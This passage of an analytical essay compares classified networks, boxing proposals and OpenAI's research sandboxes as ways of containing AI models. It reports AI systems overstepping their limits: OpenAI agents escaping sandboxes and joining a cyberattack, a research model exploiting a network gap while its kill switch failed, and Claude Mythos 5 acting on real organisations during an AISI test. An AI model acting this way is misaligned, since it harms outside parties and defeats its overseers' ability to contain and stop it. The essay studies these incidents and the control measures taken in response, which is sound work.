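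Singapore uses several of these options. It has funded SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and has a smaller model trained to understand its policies and legal documents. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, buys a commercial model and uses it with a private database to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. Lu and colleagues recommend this kind of variety, including in chips, specialists and energy suppliers. Some of them have worked on SEA-LION and the Swiss public model Apertus, so they know the practical problems well but may favour building a model more than most buyers would.

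Variety in chips is the hardest thing for customers of Google's racks to achieve. The racks run Gemini on Nvidia hardware, and customers still depend on Google for newer versions and repairs. Google can also discontinue services in its air-gapped product, and in June 2026 it began a 12-month discontinuation period for two of the product's database services. A customer can keep running old software after support ends, but it will gradually become less secure.

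These governments and companies are choosing disconnected or locally run models partly to limit a supplier's power over them, even for information that classification rules would allow on the internet. As with Claude Gov, the supplier is also less able to help, so these customers need their own people to monitor the model and switch it off.

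## Isolation imposed because of the model itself

In the earlier cases, customers isolated models to protect secrets or to limit a supplier's power over the customer. In 2026 OpenAI began isolating its own models because of what the models might do. The work involved no government secrets, and no customer had asked for it. OpenAI's decision is the strongest evidence that anyone isolates a frontier model out of fear of it.

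### Two pauses in three months

The change followed an attack by OpenAI's models. In July 2026 the company was testing unreleased models in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to limit what a program can reach. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of AI agents escaped their sandbox and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. It later acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents it was testing had acted on the internet without permission. Some of these incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

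OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, often while the model is using tools, so a model can do damage before its training is finished. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had added more controls between its riskier research and the internet, and had designed them so that a single breach would not be enough to let a model out.

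The strictest rules applied to models built for cyber work and to Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August the company had decided that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of two danger levels in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Since April 2025 the policy had required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it. The policy bases protection on what a model can do, whereas the Pentagon's Impact Levels depend on the data. It does not specifically require isolation.

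The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September, a research model was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that the "kill switch" failed.

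OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools. IANS quoted the company as explaining that its safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to run) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but it did not help much while the model kept running.

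Sending questions to a chatbot is much less serious than attacking a company. The incident may have involved more than that, since Kahn also reported that the research firm Transluce had found signs of an OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this. Even so, the company kept its most advanced research paused until 1 October, which suggests it was worried about what a model might do next time. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

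### Training without the live internet

Campbell (2026) reported the new rule on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI explained it more fully on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. Sandbox containment is part of the research stage.

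*OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted the rule because it considered offline training the most responsible choice, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet's infrastructure. Infrastructure security matters because a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous on an internet full of poorly defended systems, which OpenAI cannot fix itself.

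OpenAI has cut its training clusters off from the internet and runs separate jobs in separate virtual machines. It admits that a more capable model might still get through these barriers, so it has its strongest models continually try to escape the sandbox, reach the real internet or contact other isolated agents, in order to find the weak points first. Yudkowsky objected that a sealed box might not hold an AI smarter than the people guarding it. OpenAI apparently takes a version of that objection seriously, because it treats isolation as only one layer of protection.

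Another layer is much closer monitoring of the models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitors now track everything its frontier research models do. If one of them reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and frontier research models also stop producing output if Control Room becomes unavailable. That should help prevent a repeat of September's failed shutdown. The 35 seconds start when a person or program gives the order, so an unnoticed breach could last much longer.

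OpenAI said in August that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company would be unlikely to accept this expense and delay just for show.

OpenAI did have other reasons to act. EconoTimes reported that California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards. OpenAI must have seen some risk of lawsuits as early as July. But a company that isolates a model to avoid liability for damage is still responding to what the model might do.

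OpenAI owns the closed environment, so isolating the model there lets the company see more of what the model does and stop it faster. The Pentagon's isolation has had the opposite effect, since Anthropic lost its live monitoring when Claude Gov went onto a classified network.

### The models on sale stay connected

OpenAI stops isolating a model well before it reaches customers. The company first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions. If the results are good enough, employees can use the model with access to the internet and company systems. The company runs more tests before public release, and the finished product is usually online.

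The research pause evidently did not cover models that OpenAI had already approved for release. Dots, the company's personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, went on sale on 29 September, while the pause was still in force. OpenAI would presumably say that the released model had passed its safety reviews and the research models had not.

A model's potential danger does not by itself determine whether it is isolated, either. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both have a Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes, yet Microsoft sells GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary business customers.

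OpenAI isolates a model while still gathering evidence about how it behaves. The first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue took a similar position, wanting to keep an AI sealed until its builders were convinced it was safe. The weakness of this approach is that a company with a product to sell has strong reasons to be convinced quickly. But OpenAI's reviews do sometimes delay a launch, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

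### Testing offline

A government body has also restricted models' internet access because of how one of them behaved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it normally did. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

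The rate of about one run in five does not show how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the exercise rewarded breaking in and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. The simulated network held no real secrets, so AISI's change of practice was unrelated to classified data.

Anthropic also had trouble with tests that were meant to be offline from the start. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

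One of these cases dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 records had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. People had therefore believed for months that a system was isolated when it was not. Government networks have assessors whose job is to catch this kind of mistake.

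In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic put some of the blame on the set-up and some on the models, for "motivated reasoning" and for being willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing down their reinforcement learning to improve safety, and warned that there was no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. OpenAI and AISI therefore had to decide how much isolation was enough without a reliable measure of the danger.

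### Keeping the weights from thieves

AI companies also isolate models, or parts of them, to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, set out five levels of security for defending weights against attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable governments. For protection against the strongest attackers, RAND's proposals included completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data could leave the machines that held the weights. A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so such a limit would still let customers get their answers but would make copying the weights take a very long time.

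RAND's plan would isolate a model's weights, but it would not isolate the model in the way boxing requires. Under it, a model could answer millions of people, and even browse the web for them, while its weights stayed on heavily guarded machines. The Los Alamos arrangement is the reverse in one respect, because OpenAI had to hand over the weights so that the model could work inside a closed network.

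Current practice includes some of these ideas but not full isolation. In May 2026, OpenAI described its security practices in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the measures include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. A company that sells its models online cannot keep every copy of the weights on an isolated network.

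Model theft and model escape are becoming harder to treat as separate problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security and training sandboxing together among the measures that could block a misbehaving model inside the company. The same controls can presumably keep a spy from copying the weights out and a model from sending out a copy of itself. OpenAI's offline training environment should also make theft harder, although the company gave a different reason for it.

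### Mythos and the choice of users

Anthropic dealt with the danger of Mythos mainly by offering it only to selected organisations, and did not cut it off from the internet. Restricting access protects against people who would use the model to attack others. In the spring, Axios reported that heads of US agencies were rushing to protect their systems from attacks using Mythos while the administration was moving to deploy it across the federal government.

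Choosing users carefully protects much less against a model that exceeds its instructions. Anthropic had very good reason to trust AISI as a user, but Mythos 5 still took actions that nobody there had approved. Running the model offline would have kept those actions inside the simulation, but an offline model would be much less useful to a defender who needs to check live systems for weaknesses.

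The government has shown interest in Mythos without demanding that the model be isolated. The NSA was reportedly using it despite the Pentagon's ban, and by August officials were discussing its use in "an array of sensitive contexts", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the NSA ran Mythos on a classified network, it probably did so because the data was secret, as with Claude Gov. In that case, Mythos, which Anthropic thought too dangerous for the public, could have been offline at the NSA while other approved users had access to it online.

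### A classified network compared with a box

A classified network and the box described in the older proposals both separate a computer from the outside world, but governments did not build classified networks to contain a model. OpenAI's research environment is a third case, a working attempt at containment.

| | Box in the older proposals | OpenAI's research environment | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
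| What the barrier does | Keeps the AI's influence in | Keeps the model off the live internet | Keeps secrets in and intruders out |
| Who can talk to the model | Its programmers, through one channel | Researchers and automated training jobs | Cleared staff, possibly thousands |
| What it can act on | As little as possible | Tools and files in a sandbox | Whatever data and software the operators connect |
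| Who watches | The builders | OpenAI | The customer or cloud operator, sometimes with the developer |
| Who can stop it | The builders | OpenAI | Whoever runs the servers |
| What ends the isolation | Confidence that the AI is safe | A safety review | A decision that the data no longer needs protection |

The best argument for using a classified network to contain a model is that the network's isolation works the same way whatever it was built for. A model on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network, cannot attack a company on the public internet unless it first gets through a barrier designed to withstand foreign intelligence services. The model that got out in September exploited a configuration error in a research system that OpenAI had only recently rebuilt. Classified networks have separate equipment, approved buildings and outside assessors, and their operators have decades of practice.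 The agents that reached Hugging Face would probably have found it much harder to do so from such a network.

The models on these networks are also less worrying in some ways than the ones OpenAI keeps offline. They are mostly older versions of products that the developer has already tested and released. Because their weights are static, bad behavior that develops in one session cannot carry over to later ones unless someone installs new weights or the surrounding software stores the model's notes.

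However, the barrier is not designed for some of the dangers, because its guards are built to detect secrets going out and intruders coming in. Subtly bad advice from a model triggers neither check, and it can legally leave the network in an order or an approved report. Bostrom's box also restricted the information that came out, because people who read an AI's answers can act on its behalf. Models on classified networks, however, are put there to give answers to people who will act on them.

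The number of people with access matters too. Yudkowsky's games had one gatekeeper, who knew that the other player would try to talk their way out. About 10,000 people could in theory have reached Microsoft's GPT-4 installation for their work, and very few of them would have thought they were guarding anything except the secrets. They were also more likely than a gatekeeper to trust the model, since their employer had approved it.

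Critics of this arrangement worry most about what else is on the network. The older proposals kept a dangerous machine away from other systems, but governments run the model on the same networks as intelligence databases, targeting software and, at Los Alamos, data from nuclear tests. A model that went wrong there could do serious harm without sending any message to the outside world. The danger grows as the Pentagon installs agents because, as the court in the Anthropic case noted, a model's mistaken judgments are riskier when it acts with little or no human supervision.

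A defender of the government's approach could reply that closed networks are also divided internally. Users can open only the files they have permission to see, and a carefully installed model should have the same limits or tighter ones. This helps a great deal if operators set the permissions well. But these limits also face the strongest pressure to be loosened, because an agent that can reach more systems can do more of the work.

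The people who run the servers can turn the model off without asking anyone, but they may be unwilling to if they depend on it. The Pentagon was still moving off Claude more than six months after declaring it a security risk, because military users depended on it. OpenAI could stop its research models for 11 days with some delay to its research, but a command in the middle of a war might keep a suspect model running because losing it would seem worse.

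A classified network is therefore a good barrier against a model accidentally damaging computers outside it, but a poor substitute for the other safeguards in the boxing proposals, especially close monitoring by a small group of people who know the system well.

### How much safety depends on monitoring

Losing the developer's monitoring would matter less if companies had other good grounds for thinking their models safe. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of aims the developers did not intend, was low. It reasoned that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. An appendix described how the company monitors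 the models its staff use, including some checks made only after a model has acted.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

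Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have removed it.

Monitoring has gaps even when a developer runs the model on its own systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi pointed to a case Anthropic disclosed, in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. So it would be unfair to compare a classified network with a perfectly supervised one.

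Jurkovic and colleagues partly support both sides of the argument about classified networks. If today's models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection remains when a model is moved to a network where its developer cannot monitor it. A model is no more capable on SIPRNet than elsewhere, although it may have access to more dangerous things there.

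But that protection shrinks with every new generation, and the White House and the Pentagon both want the newest models on closed networks as fast as possible. As models improve, the argument for their safety will have to rely more on alignment training and monitoring. The customer receives the alignment training with the weights but will have to do the monitoring itself, and OpenAI learned how much monitoring was necessary only after two failures in one summer. An outside reviewer like METR would have trouble checking the customer's monitoring, since it would need a clearance, the agency's permission, and further permission to publish anything.
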